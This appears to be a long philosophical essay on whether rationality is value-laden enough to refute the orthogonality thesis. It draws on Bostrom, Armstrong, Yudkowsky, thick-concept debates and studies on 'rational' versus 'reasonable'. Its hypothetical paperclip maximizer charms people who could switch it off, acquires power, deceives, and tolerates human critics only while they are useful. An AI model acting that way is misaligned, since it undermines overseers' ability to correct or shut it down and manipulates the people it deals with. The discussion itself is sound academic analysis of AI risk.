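# Is instrumental rationality value-laden enough to undercut the orthogonality thesis?

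## What does the orthogonality thesis claim, and what would refute it?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an artificial mind could in principle combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. A machine far more intelligent than any human might care about human welfare or only about the number of paperclips in the universe, and its intelligence would not determine which. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and it has since become a common premise in arguments that advanced AI could endanger humanity.

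The orthogonality thesis matters in large part because, if true, it undermines a hope many people have, that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to work out right from wrong, and would then behave well. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence*, a longer defence of the thesis, is a reply to this hope. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article that he edits with others, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the practical consequence. People can build a benevolent AI, but if they get it wrong, the AI will not become benevolent on its own.

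The opposing philosophical suspicion is that reasoning well already involves having certain values, so an excellent reasoner could not want just anything. A recent defense, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), describes evolved intelligence as "inherently value-laden" and dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic. Whether this refutes the orthogonality thesis depends on what the thesis claims and what "value-laden" means.

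### Final goals and the exceptions

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the example to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. The AI will want steel, electricity and money. It may also learn metallurgy and try to charm anyone who could switch it off. These goals are all instrumental, and it would drop any of them if it learned of a quicker way to get paperclips. Nothing it could learn about wire or factories would give it a similar reason to give up its final goal.

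Bostrom pictures the thesis as a graph, with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Almost every point on the graph is a logically possible agent, and the words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives. A system may also need some minimum of intelligence to have goals, because its goals must somehow connect with its decisions. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long.

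Armstrong goes further and concedes that the thesis, read literally, is false. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be an idiot!") and goals so unwieldy that they cripple any agent that holds them, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. Yudkowsky also excludes goals that no agent could achieve under any incentive, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Armstrong's restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. He specifies high intelligence because the claim is easy to establish for low intelligence, since one can always make an agent less intelligent.

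All of these exceptions come from memory, logic or self-reference. None of them excludes a goal for being pointless or cruel, so a critic who wants to show that good reasoning rules out the goal of making paperclips has to find a different kind of exception.

### Intelligence and "rationality"

By intelligence Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He is willing to call this instrumental rationality. He keeps the bare word "rationality" out of the thesis, though, because some philosophers use it for a "normatively thicker" concept, one that passes judgment on an agent's preferences as well as on its planning. (Derek Parfit, for instance, thought it irrational to be indifferent to one's own pain whenever it falls on a future Tuesday. Bostrom takes no stand on that, so long as such a person could still be intelligent.)

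The legal philosopher John Danaher's blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) illustrates the difference with a person whose great desire is to count every blade of grass in the world. Philosophers sometimes call such a person irrational for that desire alone. Economists generally ask only whether the person has consistently ordered preferences and acts on them, without judging the desire itself. Bostrom's notion of intelligence is close to the economists' notion of rationality, but adds a large amount of practical competence.

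Armstrong likens the orthogonality thesis to David Hume's eighteenth-century view that reason and morality are independent. The thesis is narrower, because Armstrong replaces reason and morality with the "normatively thinner" concepts of intelligence and final goals. He prefers the word "efficiency" because he thinks even "intelligence" has too many connotations. His only test is whether the agent achieves its goals across a wide range of situations, by whatever inner process.

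The thesis may now seem true by definition. Danaher suspected roughly this in an earlier post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), and accused Bostrom of playing "a dubious definitional game". Bostrom's defence is that anyone who wants to know what a system will do should look at its instrumental skill, whatever they think of its goals. That seems right as far as it goes. Yudkowsky makes the same point with Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that would enclose a star to capture its energy. If an agent can build one, he argues, it hardly matters whether philosophers call the agent intelligent.

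But part of Danaher's complaint survives. He thought that great skill at prediction and planning would itself make people unable to stay indifferent to future Tuesdays. This is a claim about the skill's effects, so Bostrom cannot avoid it by definition. If a good enough planner really could not keep some goals, then intelligence would limit which goals an agent can have, even on the thin definition. Any serious version of the objection has to make this kind of claim.

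### Possible minds and likely minds

Bostrom claims only that most combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and he adds in a footnote that this does not make any given combination easy to build. The thesis is easy to misread because of its name. In statistics and computer science, orthogonal properties are ones that can vary independently, and readers may assume that they do, as though a clever machine's goals were a random draw from all possible goals. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi would probably be easier to make than one with humanlike values. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also says that any method of growing AIs will instil some preferences more readily than others.

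An argument about what is likely can succeed without refuting the thesis. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, for example, grants that pure reason cannot compel a mind that starts from no assumptions, but argues that competition among AIs would favour some goals over others. The charge of unrealism in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* is also, on its face, about likelihood. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning about the world and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, capable systems might turn out moral by default. Dung points out that this is strictly compatible with the thesis, although it would considerably weaken the arguments for existential risk.

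Conversely, establishing the thesis does not show that dangerous goals are probable. It implies the more modest conclusion of *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal.

Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, on which an intelligent paperclip maximizer exists somewhere in the space of possible designs, from a strong form, on which such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything about itself. The strong form is the most useful one for testing the objection. It claims more than that such an agent is possible, but does not claim that one is likely. If aliens offered humanity a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special intellectual difficulty in working out how to make a great many. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips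 for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as people who do it for the money. The strong form would be false if such an agent could go on wanting paperclips only by never noticing how pointless they are, and if that blind spot made it a worse planner.

To refute the thesis, then, a critic would have to show that the goal itself causes a loss of ability. Dung reaches much the same standard by a different argument, holding that a critic needs to show that an agent cannot have or acquire some problem-solving abilities unless it holds particular final goals.

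The weak form is even harder to deny. Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Given a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes), AIXI maximizes it about as well as anything could. No computer can run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines asking such an agent to design a smaller machine that could exist in our world and would serve the same goal. If the agent could succeed, the smaller machine is possible. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore hold that, for some goal, the agent would fail, and so would a highly motivated human society, even with a million years to work on it.

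AIXI is weaker evidence about goals like paperclips than it first appears. As Yudkowsky notes, a computable relative of AIXI can only be given goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and not about things like the number of diamonds in the world. He does not count this against the thesis, which requires only that for each goal there is some design that can pursue it.

Armstrong also distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for the superintelligences that people might actually build. *Incompleteness* is the claim that there are some goals these machines could not have. *Convergence* is the much stronger claim that they would all end up with one of a small set of goals. He finds convergence very unlikely, because designers who wanted some other goal would anticipate the drift and do everything they could to prevent it. He admits that this argument is weaker against incompleteness.

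### The objection in premises

The objection from value-laden rationality can now be put in four steps:

1. High intelligence requires rationality.
2. Rationality contains values.
3. Those values limit the final goals that a rational agent can have.
4. So not every final goal can go with high intelligence.

Danaher sets out a shorter version, in which a rational agent cannot sustain certain preferences, and the thesis is false if there is any preference that an intelligent agent cannot sustain. That last step makes the thesis too easy to refute. Bostrom's wording is "more or less any", which allows for a single odd exception such as indifference to Tuesdays. How much the conclusion at step 4 damages the thesis depends on how many goals are ruled out, and which ones.

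The bigger problem is that "rationality" has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) distinguishes structural from substantive rationality. Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's own attitudes. A woman is structurally irrational if she intends to shop for groceries today and believes she must get on her bike now to do it, but does not intend to get on her bike. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are. A man who stakes his life savings on a horse race may be perfectly coherent but still substantively irrational, because he has strong reasons not to do it.

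Step 1 is easy to accept if rationality means instrumental skill, perhaps with considerable coherence, while step 3 is easy to accept if it means substantive rationality, because reasons can then count against ends as well as means. An argument that switches between these meanings is invalid, so the critic must argue that enough instrumental skill brings substantive rationality with it.

Philosophers disagree about whether reason can set or condemn final ends. Humeans hold that reason serves desires and cannot do either by itself, while Kantians hold that reason itself places requirements on ends, some of them moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* treats it as an open question whether the norms that bind a deliberating agent offer resources for criticising ends or are "exclusively instrumental". The orthogonality thesis fits most easily with the Humean view,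 though Bostrom denies that it depends on Hume. He argues that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a very intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs, or might have desires strong enough to override them.

### Four senses of "value-laden"

The word "values" in step 2 is as ambiguous as "rationality". Someone who calls reasoning value-laden may mean any of the following.

1. The ranking sense: a reasoner needs some goal by which to rank its options.
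2. The coherence sense: a reasoner is subject to norms such as "take the means to your ends".
3. The ends sense: good reasoning rules out some final goals.
4. The moral sense: good reasoning rules out immoral final goals.

Reasoning about what to do is certainly value-laden in the sense that it ranks outcomes. A paperclip maximizer ranks whatever leads to more paperclips above whatever leads to fewer. If a new process might multiply production enormously but could also end it permanently, the machine needs a way to decide whether the gamble is justified. A cautious design might adopt something like the principle that it ought never to risk its existing paperclips. One can call this a rudimentary morality that emerges in any agent with a goal, since an agent can't plan without ordering outcomes. But all of these judgments take the paperclip goal as given, so someone who believes in this kind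 of emergent morality should still concede that the ultimate goal is arbitrary.

Yudkowsky would object even to the word "morality" here. The maximizer he describes calculates only facts, namely how many paperclips each plan would lead to and which plan would lead to more. It ranks plans by the relation "leads to more paperclips than", where humans would use "is better than", and it can do this without any opinion about what is good. Whether to call that relation a value is a question about words, and the answer doesn't affect which goals are possible.

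*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* largely relies on the ranking sense and adds an evolutionary history. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values built in. This is a good explanation of why every animal intelligence has values, and why those values tend to concern things like food and danger, but it does not show that an intelligence with a different history must have the same values. The thesis also does not require goals and reasoning to be separate parts of a mind. Armstrong accepts that neural networks and human beings have no such neat division, and still defends the thesis for them.

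The coherence sense involves a real norm, which an agent can violate, but the norm does not specify which ends to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example adapted from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver, yet does not intend to use one. Jo is irrational, and could resolve the irrationality equally well by giving up the murder or by deciding to use the cleaver. People who disagree about whether an end is worth pursuing can still agree that it is incoherent to intend the end and refuse the means.

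Norms like this exclude combinations of attitudes that clash. A single-minded paperclip maximizer has about as few clashing attitudes as an agent can have, so it meets a requirement of coherence, and the requirement does not refute the orthogonality thesis.

The thesis starts to weaken under the ends sense. If the nature of good reasoning prevented a sufficiently good reasoner from having the goal of counting grass, then some combinations of intelligence and goals would be impossible for a reason that Bostrom's list of exceptions does not cover. How much this matters depends on which goals are ruled out, which might be only a few bizarre patterns of concern or every goal that people find pointless.

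Even if many goals were ruled out, people might be no safer, because the remaining goals may be no kinder than the ones ruled out. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues, on grounds of selection rather than reason, that if AI goals tend towards anything in the end, they tend towards the growth of intelligence itself, which may not be compatible with human beings. Yudkowsky reports, with some caution about the exact wording, that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that only some goals would remain stable when a powerful AI reflects on itself, and that the human-friendly goals might be among the unstable ones.

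Only the moral sense would bring safety, because only in that sense does good reasoning exclude the goals people fear, and do so for the reason people fear them. A familiar argument for it is that more intelligent agents have more accurate beliefs, including moral ones, and that if accurate moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, a superintelligence could not remain indifferent to morality. *The domain of orthogonality* argues, against Bostrom, that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of the graph. Bostrom answers that an agent might have flawless instrumental rationality and still lack whatever faculty is needed to understand such truths fully. Dung adds that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning, so a superintelligence could give the best available answers to ethical questions and have no wish to act on them.

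The moral sense therefore has to be true of any capable agent, not only of those that count as "fully rational". If immoral goals stop a machine from counting as fully rational but leave its planning intact, the machine is as dangerous as before. A further condition is that human extinction not be morally good. Dung notes in a footnote that if it were, a morally adequate superintelligence might still bring it about, and he thinks people probably ought not to resist in that case.

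## Are "rational" and "reasonable" value-laden concepts?

Much of the objection's appeal comes from its vocabulary. Calling people rational or reasonable is normally praise, and a machine that would kill everyone to make paperclips does not seem to deserve praise. If the praise is part of what the words mean, perhaps no such machine could be rational or, therefore, highly intelligent. Whether that follows depends on how a word can both describe and praise, and on whether "rational", "reasonable" and "intelligent" all do so in the same way.

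### Thick concepts

A person who calls an act cruel condemns it, as they would by calling it wrong, but also implies that somebody suffered and that whoever caused the suffering enjoyed it or did not care. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called concepts like cruelty "thick" and concepts like good, wrong and ought "thin". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* quotes his description of thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". Whether "cruel" applies depends on the facts, since many bad acts are not cruel, and anyone who sees that an act would be cruel usually has a reason not to do it.

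Not all thick concepts are moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* also lists practical ones, such as shrewd and imprudent, and epistemic ones (to do with belief and knowledge), such as open-minded and gullible. So a word for good thinking can be thick without implying that the thinker's ends are good, as when a swindler is shrewd in how he cheats people.

In 1958, Philippa Foot used rudeness, which would now be called a thick concept, to attack the "is-ought gap", the principle, usually credited to Hume, that no conclusion about what is good or ought to be done follows from purely factual premises. She proposed that behaviour is rude when it causes offence by indicating lack of respect. Anyone who grants that a remark did this cannot consistently deny that it was rude. But calling it rude condemns it, so a condemnation follows from a plain description. If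 Foot was right, a critic of the orthogonality thesis might hope to argue from a neutral account of what a paperclip maximizer does to the conclusion that it is unreasonable.

R. M. Hare, Foot's main target, replied that the same form of argument would oblige anyone who knows that a man comes from Germany to share the contempt in an ethnic slur for Germans. Eklund (2011), in *What are Thick Concepts?*, makes a similar point with "lewd". People who reject the prudish view of sex behind that word can agree that a dance was an overt display of sexuality without seeing anything bad in it. But Eklund does not think declining to use the word solves their problem, because if the dance was lewd, it stays lewd whatever they call it.

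Foot herself allowed for a man who rejects the practice of praise and blame that goes with "polite" and "rude". Arguments with him about what is rude, she wrote, "would not so much break down as never begin". An indifferent machine could be like this man. It could also go further, agreeing that its plan is rude or cruel and then carrying it out. Foot's argument is about which statements follow from which, and someone can accept a valid inference without caring about its conclusion.

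### How description and evaluation fit together

Hare and Simon Blackburn think the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can be separated. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) gives the simplest version of this view, though it examines the view rather than defending it. An act is tactful if it has some non-evaluative feature T and is good in virtue of having T. T would remain without the goodness, and someone who cares nothing for tact could still detect it. Hare admitted that English rarely has a neutral word for T, but thought that tone of voice or scare quotes could serve the same purpose. Blackburn goes further and holds that there are no thick concepts, only loaded terms.

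John McDowell and Hilary Putnam think the descriptive and evaluative sides of such concepts are inseparable. Putnam often used the word "cruel" as an example. Telling a parent that their child's teacher is very cruel already criticizes him, without adding that he is a bad teacher. But a historian can also use the word to explain an event, by writing that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion. Putnam saw no way to separate the word's description from its evaluation. McDowell's reason was that someone who stood wholly outside the values behind a concept could not predict how insiders would apply it to new cases.

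That reason supports inseparability less than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an analysis by Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka on which a courageous act is good because the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than that harm. The parts of the concept are distinct, but no one can apply it without judging which goods are worth the risk. Elstein and Hurka call this judgment an embedded evaluation, and it explains McDowell's outsider without fusing fact and value.

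Pekka Väyrynen argues that the praise or blame conveyed by words like "lewd" and "chaste" is not part of their meaning. When someone calls a show lewd, hearers assume that the speaker disapproves, because most people who use the word do. The speaker's main point is that the show fits the description, while the disapproval is background and normally "not at issue". Someone who dislikes the ideal of chastity will hesitate to say that Isolde is chaste, but will hesitate just as much to say that she isn't, or to ask whether she is. Denying a statement or turning it into a question normally removes any commitment to its content, so the approval seems not to be part of that content. People can also use "lewd" without disapproving, as when they complain that a carnival wasn't lewd and hope it will be next year. The dispute is still open, and one objection to Väyrynen is that "that was cruel, and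 not bad in any way" sounds close to a contradiction, as one would expect if badness were part of the meaning of "cruel".

### Rational but unreasonable

In a 1953 article, the philosopher W. M. Sibley distinguished rational people, who pursue whatever ends they have intelligently, from reasonable people, who are willing to act on principles from which they and others can reason in common. John Rawls adopted this distinction in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In his sense, reasonable people propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do. He pointed out that we can call a proposal perfectly rational, given the proposers' strong bargaining position, and still highly unreasonable.

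"Reasonable" looks thick on almost any account. It resembles "courageous" as Elstein and Hurka analyse it, because reasonable people give the claims of others the weight they deserve, and we can't identify such people without some view of how much weight that is. Hare would separate the word's description (listens to objections, accepts a fair compromise) from the approval it expresses. McDowell and Putnam would deny that any description separated from approval picks out the same people as "reasonable" does. Väyrynen would treat the approval as background, but his view allows the word's meaning to contain an embedded evaluation. All three accounts can therefore agree that a machine that gives human claims no weight is unreasonable.

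"Rational" is harder because it is ambiguous. In the substantive sense it is evaluative, since someone has to judge which considerations are good reasons. In the instrumental sense it refers to the agent's ends but not to their worth. Hare could again split it into a description, choosing effective means, and an approving tone. An inseparabilist might reply that "effective" is already an evaluation. Perhaps it is, but only in the way that calling a knife good is an evaluation of how well it cuts, whatever it is used for. On Väyrynen's account the approval is a default that speakers can cancel, as they do when they describe a murder as coldly rational.

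"Intelligent" is used much like "rational" in the instrumental sense, though it expresses stronger admiration. People say that a brilliant forger wasted his intelligence, which makes sense only if he had intelligence and put it to poor use. Speakers may also find this admiration easy to withdraw. Experiments by Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that speakers can cancel the evaluation more easily with positive thick terms than with negative ones.

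The inseparability account offers the critic the most. Suppose that everyday "intelligent" fuses cleverness with some wisdom about what is worth doing, and that no neutral word matches it. Bostrom could then give up the word, as Armstrong nearly does in preferring "efficiency". People could still define another concept, skill at prediction and planning, and ask which goals can go with it. To prevent this, the critic would have to show that nobody can specify that skill without judging the ends it serves. That seems hopeless for a goal like making paperclips, since success can be measured by counting them.

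### What ordinary speakers mean

Psychologists have found that people outside philosophy also draw Sibley's contrast. In *Folk standards of sound judgment*, Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) began by asking 239 online workers for the first three characteristics that came to mind for people who behave rationally and for people who behave reasonably. The workers named thoughtfulness, calmness and intelligence for both. They named logic and the suppression of emotion more often for rational people, and honesty, kindness and fairness more often for reasonable people.

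The team then listed the hundred nouns that most often follow each adjective in more than five billion words of online news. Coders who did not know the hypothesis judged that 40% of the nouns after "reasonable" concerned context or other people (such as "precaution"), compared with 4% of those after "rational". The split was similar in Spanish, Portuguese and Russian texts.

In economic games, participants expected a reasonable person to be more generous and cooperative than a rational one. In the Dictator Game, one player divides $10 with a stranger who must accept the offer, and participants expected a reasonable person to share between 7 and 20% more than a rational one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate. Of 387 participants, 303 expected a reasonable person to cooperate, but only 190 expected a rational person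 to. The words also affected behaviour a little. Among 1,116 people who played the Dictator Game after recalling something they had done, those who recalled a reasonable action offered $4.28 on average, and those who recalled a rational action offered $3.96.

Participants in these studies distinguished reasonableness from kindness, judging it reasonable but not kind to punish a partner who had failed to return their cooperation. A replication in Pakistan found the same expectations about sharing among street merchants and rural barterers. Among bank managers, the difference was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance.

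In the most telling result for the orthogonality thesis, participants were asked who should act for them in games, negotiations and legal disputes. They generally preferred a rational agent for themselves and a reasonable one for the other side. They seem to have seen rationality as what gets results and reasonableness as something they would like in an opponent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary people regard the two as a single virtue.

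In *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good*, Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues (2025) found that when people listed the qualities of someone with sound judgment, they associated both "rational" and "reasonable" with "thoughtful" more than with "intuitive". Participants who rated a reasonable person as more analytical also tended to rate that person as more moral, and this link was weaker when they rated a rational person. The everyday concept of reasonableness therefore connects thinking well with treating people well more closely than the concept of rationality does.

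The same question arises in law, where many rules depend on what a reasonable person would do. Scholars disagree about whether that means what people do on average or what they should do. Tobia (2018) argues, partly from experiments on ordinary judgments, that the standard blends both. On this view, if people think the average driver exceeds the speed limit by ten miles an hour and the ideal driver never exceeds it, they will think the reasonable driver exceeds it by somewhere between zero and ten. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, adds that the evidence counts against treating ordinary reasonableness as either an intuitive cost-benefit analysis or a demanding moral test.

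If Tobia is right, reasonableness is a poor candidate for a standard that binds every possible mind. It depends partly on what members of a community do on average, and a community of paperclip maximizers would have very different averages. The standard is also not very demanding, so a machine that met it might still do things that fall well short of the ideal.

### What people expect of an intelligent machine

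"Intelligent" might still carry moral expectations that "rational" does not. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett regard both intelligence and morality as thick concepts and test whether people infer one from the other. They ran nine preregistered studies (with hypotheses fixed in advance) with a total of 3,895 participants. In one, people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, and learned that experts had rated the agent's intelligence either extremely high or very low. Participants expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral, whether it was a man or a machine. In another study, participants first rated an agent of very low intelligence or morality, then read that a breakthrough had greatly raised that trait. A leap in intelligence improved the AI's moral ratings more than Tom's.

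"Moral" could mean only "knows right from wrong", so the later studies measured moral competence and moral motivation separately. Competence covered understanding norms, predicting good and bad outcomes and explaining why an act was right, while motivation covered wanting to avoid harm, to help and to be fair. The researchers told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, which is very close to Bostrom's definition, but participants still inferred both traits. In the last study, 365 participants, about half of whom read about the AI and the rest about Tom, used a slider to show how much a jump in intelligence would change each trait. For the AI, the average expected rise was 1.25 standard deviations in competence and 0.92 in motivation.

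These large effects show that many people do not find the orthogonality thesis intuitive, but not that morality is part of the concept of intelligence. People also expect doctors to be well paid, though good pay is not part of the concept of a doctor. The participants who read about the AI also expected the jump in intelligence to make it more dangerous, by 0.46 standard deviations, which would be strange if they thought superhuman intelligence guaranteed good motives. Myers and Everett suggest that participants may be projecting a human pattern onto machines or assuming that developers would build an ethical product, but doubt that either fully explains the results.

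If the concept did include good motives, though, people would refuse to call a ruthless machine intelligent, however good it was at achieving its goals. Those goals would stay the same, because they would come from the machine's design and training, not from how people in Britain, where the participants lived, use the word "intelligent". Myers and Everett accept this, writing that even if the public rejected the orthogonality thesis in the strongest terms, it "could still be true (or false)". They worry about misplaced trust. In the last study, participants who expected a larger rise in the agent's moral motivation also tended to expect a larger rise in its trustworthiness, so people may come to trust a machine for motives they have inferred from its competence.

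### Putnam on the values in science

Putnam gives the critic better support than facts about usage do. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), he argued that science itself depends on values. Many theories can fit the same data, and scientists choose among them by judging which is simpler, more coherent or more plausible. Putnam called these standards epistemic values because they guide judgments about what one ought to believe. His example was Alfred North Whitehead's 1922 theory of gravitation. Like Einstein's, it agreed with the observations then available, but physicists accepted Einstein's theory and rejected Whitehead's some fifty years before anyone thought of an observation that could decide between them.

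One could object that simplicity is merely a sign of truth that has proved reliable, not a value. Putnam answered that nobody can check its reliability independently. To see how often simple theories have turned out true, we need an account of what the world is like, and we arrived at ours by preferring simple and coherent theories.

Putnam also wanted to show that people can argue rationally about ends. Mayer (2023) explains his argument in *On Putnam's concept of practical rationality*. If describing the world already requires value judgments, then value judgments cannot be mere expressions of taste, and ethics can be objective without a special realm of moral properties. According to Mayer, about half of Putnam's critics dismiss this entanglement of fact and value as nothing new, while the other half defend a strict division between the two.

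A defender of orthogonality can accept the entanglement. No machine could predict anything if it treated all the hypotheses that fit its data as equally good, since under some of them the laws of nature will soon change. High intelligence therefore requires something like epistemic values. AIXI, the ideal agent in Armstrong's argument, gives more weight to simpler hypotheses by definition, but it does so whatever its utility function. Simple and accurate theories of metallurgy help a paperclip maximizer make paperclips. How much evidence it should gather before acting depends on how bad a mistake would be, which it can measure in lost paperclips.

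Epistemic values may rule out a few goals. An agent could hardly reason well while wanting, for its own sake, to believe as many contradictions as possible. But such goals are about the agent's own thinking, and they belong with the exceptions that Bostrom and Armstrong already allow. A machine that valued simplicity and coherence for their own sake would also do little to undercut the thesis. It would want elegant physical theories as well as many paperclips, and neither desire includes any concern for people.

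Mayer mentions that the reviewer Joseph Agassi took one of the main theses of Putnam's book to be that there is more to values than moral imperatives. This makes Putnam's argument less useful to a critic of the orthogonality thesis, because if simplicity counts as a value, finding values in rationality no longer suggests that it contains moral ones. Putnam may have removed a bad reason for thinking that ethics cannot be objective, but moral standards still differ greatly from standards like simplicity and coherence. Ignoring coherence will soon make an agent fail at whatever it is trying to do, while ignoring cruelty may not.

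Putnam had an argument that would narrow the gap. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, he held that people solve social problems best when everyone is free to criticise and experiment, so the full use of intelligence requires democracy. If the same were true of machines, the best reasoner would have to respect other people's freedom to object. The argument is a good one for societies of fallible people with roughly equal abilities. However, a machine might value criticism only as a means. It would then have a reason to tolerate human critics for as long as they were useful, but it could also get some criticism from copies of itself.

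### The charge of equivocation

Using "rational" and "reasonable" interchangeably can make the orthogonality thesis look absurd. The argument would be that a superintelligence is supremely rational, that a rational being listens to reason, and that anyone who listens to reason can see that it is unreasonable to turn people into paperclips. "Rational" first means good at prediction and planning here, but by the end it means reasonable, which implies regard for other people. Sibley's distinction was meant to keep those two ideas apart.

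The more values "reasonable" includes, the stronger the charge of equivocation becomes. If being reasonable requires due regard for other people's claims, then a paperclip maximizer is unreasonable by definition, but that does not make it any worse at chemistry or deception. The critic can keep adding values until no reasonable agent could have a monstrous goal, but each addition makes it less obvious that a highly capable agent has to be reasonable.

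The critic might answer that good thinking really is reasonableness, and that the instrumental notion is a thin abstraction from it. That could well be right about the English phrase "good thinking". A paperclip maximizer would then think badly, but in a sense that doesn't make it any less able to make paperclips.

A better answer is that reasonableness is itself a useful skill. In the 2025 studies by Grossmann and colleagues, 284 people chose between a rational and a reasonable person for eleven social roles. They tended to want a rational army captain or chief executive and a reasonable parent or school principal, and on average they rated both qualities as at least moderately necessary across the roles. The researchers explain this by proposing that people associate rationality with well-defined problems, and reasonableness with ill-defined ones that have no clear rules and involve values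 that can't be measured on a single scale. Dealing with human societies is clearly an ill-defined problem. A machine without reasonableness might therefore be bad at many tasks, and that would be the real loss of ability needed to refute the orthogonality thesis.

The everyday concept of reasonableness combines sensitivity to context with concern for others, but pursuing goals skillfully seems to require only the sensitivity. A con man pays close attention to each victim's circumstances, loyalties and sense of fairness, and uses all of it against them. Most people would call him unreasonable but not unskilled. The critic of the orthogonality thesis needs a reason why no one at the highest levels of skill could be like him, and the meaning of "reasonable" does not provide one.

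## Can an agent understand value-laden concepts without sharing the values?

A paperclip maximizer that had to negotiate with people would need to know what they consider fair. If it offered a mining town a deal that the residents found insulting, they might call the police or refuse to sell. More generally, it would have to predict how people will apply words like "fair", "cruel" and "rude" to new situations. If McDowell is right, nobody can do this from wholly outside the values behind the words. If getting inside those values meant coming to hold them, then indifference to people would make a machine worse at dealing with them. The goal itself would then reduce the machine's ability, which is what a refutation of the orthogonality thesis requires.

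### The disentangling argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs McDowell's 1981 argument roughly as follows:

1. Suppose "cruel" can be separated into a neutral description, which fits exactly the acts that competent speakers call cruel, and a negative attitude towards those acts.
2. Then someone could learn which acts the word covers, including new ones, without understanding why anyone objects to them.
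3. Nobody could learn the word that way.
4. So "cruel" cannot be separated into such a description and an attitude.

The controversial step is 3. People call it cruel to beat a dog, to read someone's diary aloud at a party, or to say nothing when a frightened child asks a question. These acts don't look alike. "Causes pain" covers all of them but also covers dentistry, and the obvious repairs, such as "needless pain" or "undeserved pain", are themselves evaluative. Philosophers call a concept shapeless if the things it covers have nothing in common that anyone could identify in non-evaluative terms. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, which nobody could have learned by reflecting on the meaning of "water". If cruelty is shapeless, English lacks a non-evaluative word for what cruel acts share, and no discovery of that kind could supply one.

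As Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, McDowell drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule. Any list of past examples can be continued in many ways. Speakers agree about the next case because they notice the same similarities, and with "cruel" those similarities are evaluative. An outsider given the list of examples would not know how to continue it.

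Shapelessness is hard to defend. Roberts argues that it brings with it a radical holism, on which a feature that counts against one act may count in favour of another. It also has to fit the fact that children learn "cruel" from a limited number of examples, using brains that are physical systems. Another physical system could presumably do whatever a brain does to sort cruel acts from kind ones. Even if step 3 is true, it implies only that a learner has to understand the point of the concept, and a learner may be able to understand why people object to cruelty without objecting to it.

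### Learning a concept without adopting it

Bernard Williams accepted McDowell's argument but didn't think the learner had to come to share the values. His example was an anthropologist studying a community with a concept such as chastity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams held that she must at least "grasp imaginatively" the concept's evaluative point, which means imagining that she accepts it in order to anticipate how the community will use the word. Such a sympathetic observer can predict the next use, and even join in discussions about it, without wanting to be chaste herself.

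Similarly, people who leave a strict religion can usually still tell what their old congregation would call blasphemous, years after they stop minding blasphemy. They learned the concept while they cared about it, but the anthropologist never cared about it.

A better objection is that the anthropologist's imagination draws on values she already has. She may not care about chastity, but she knows what it is to feel ashamed or to think something beneath her. A machine that wanted only paperclips would have no such values to draw on. It might be the kind of outsider that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy briefly considers, one who cannot accept the point of "morally good" even in imagination. The encyclopedia considers such a person very strange but not impossible.

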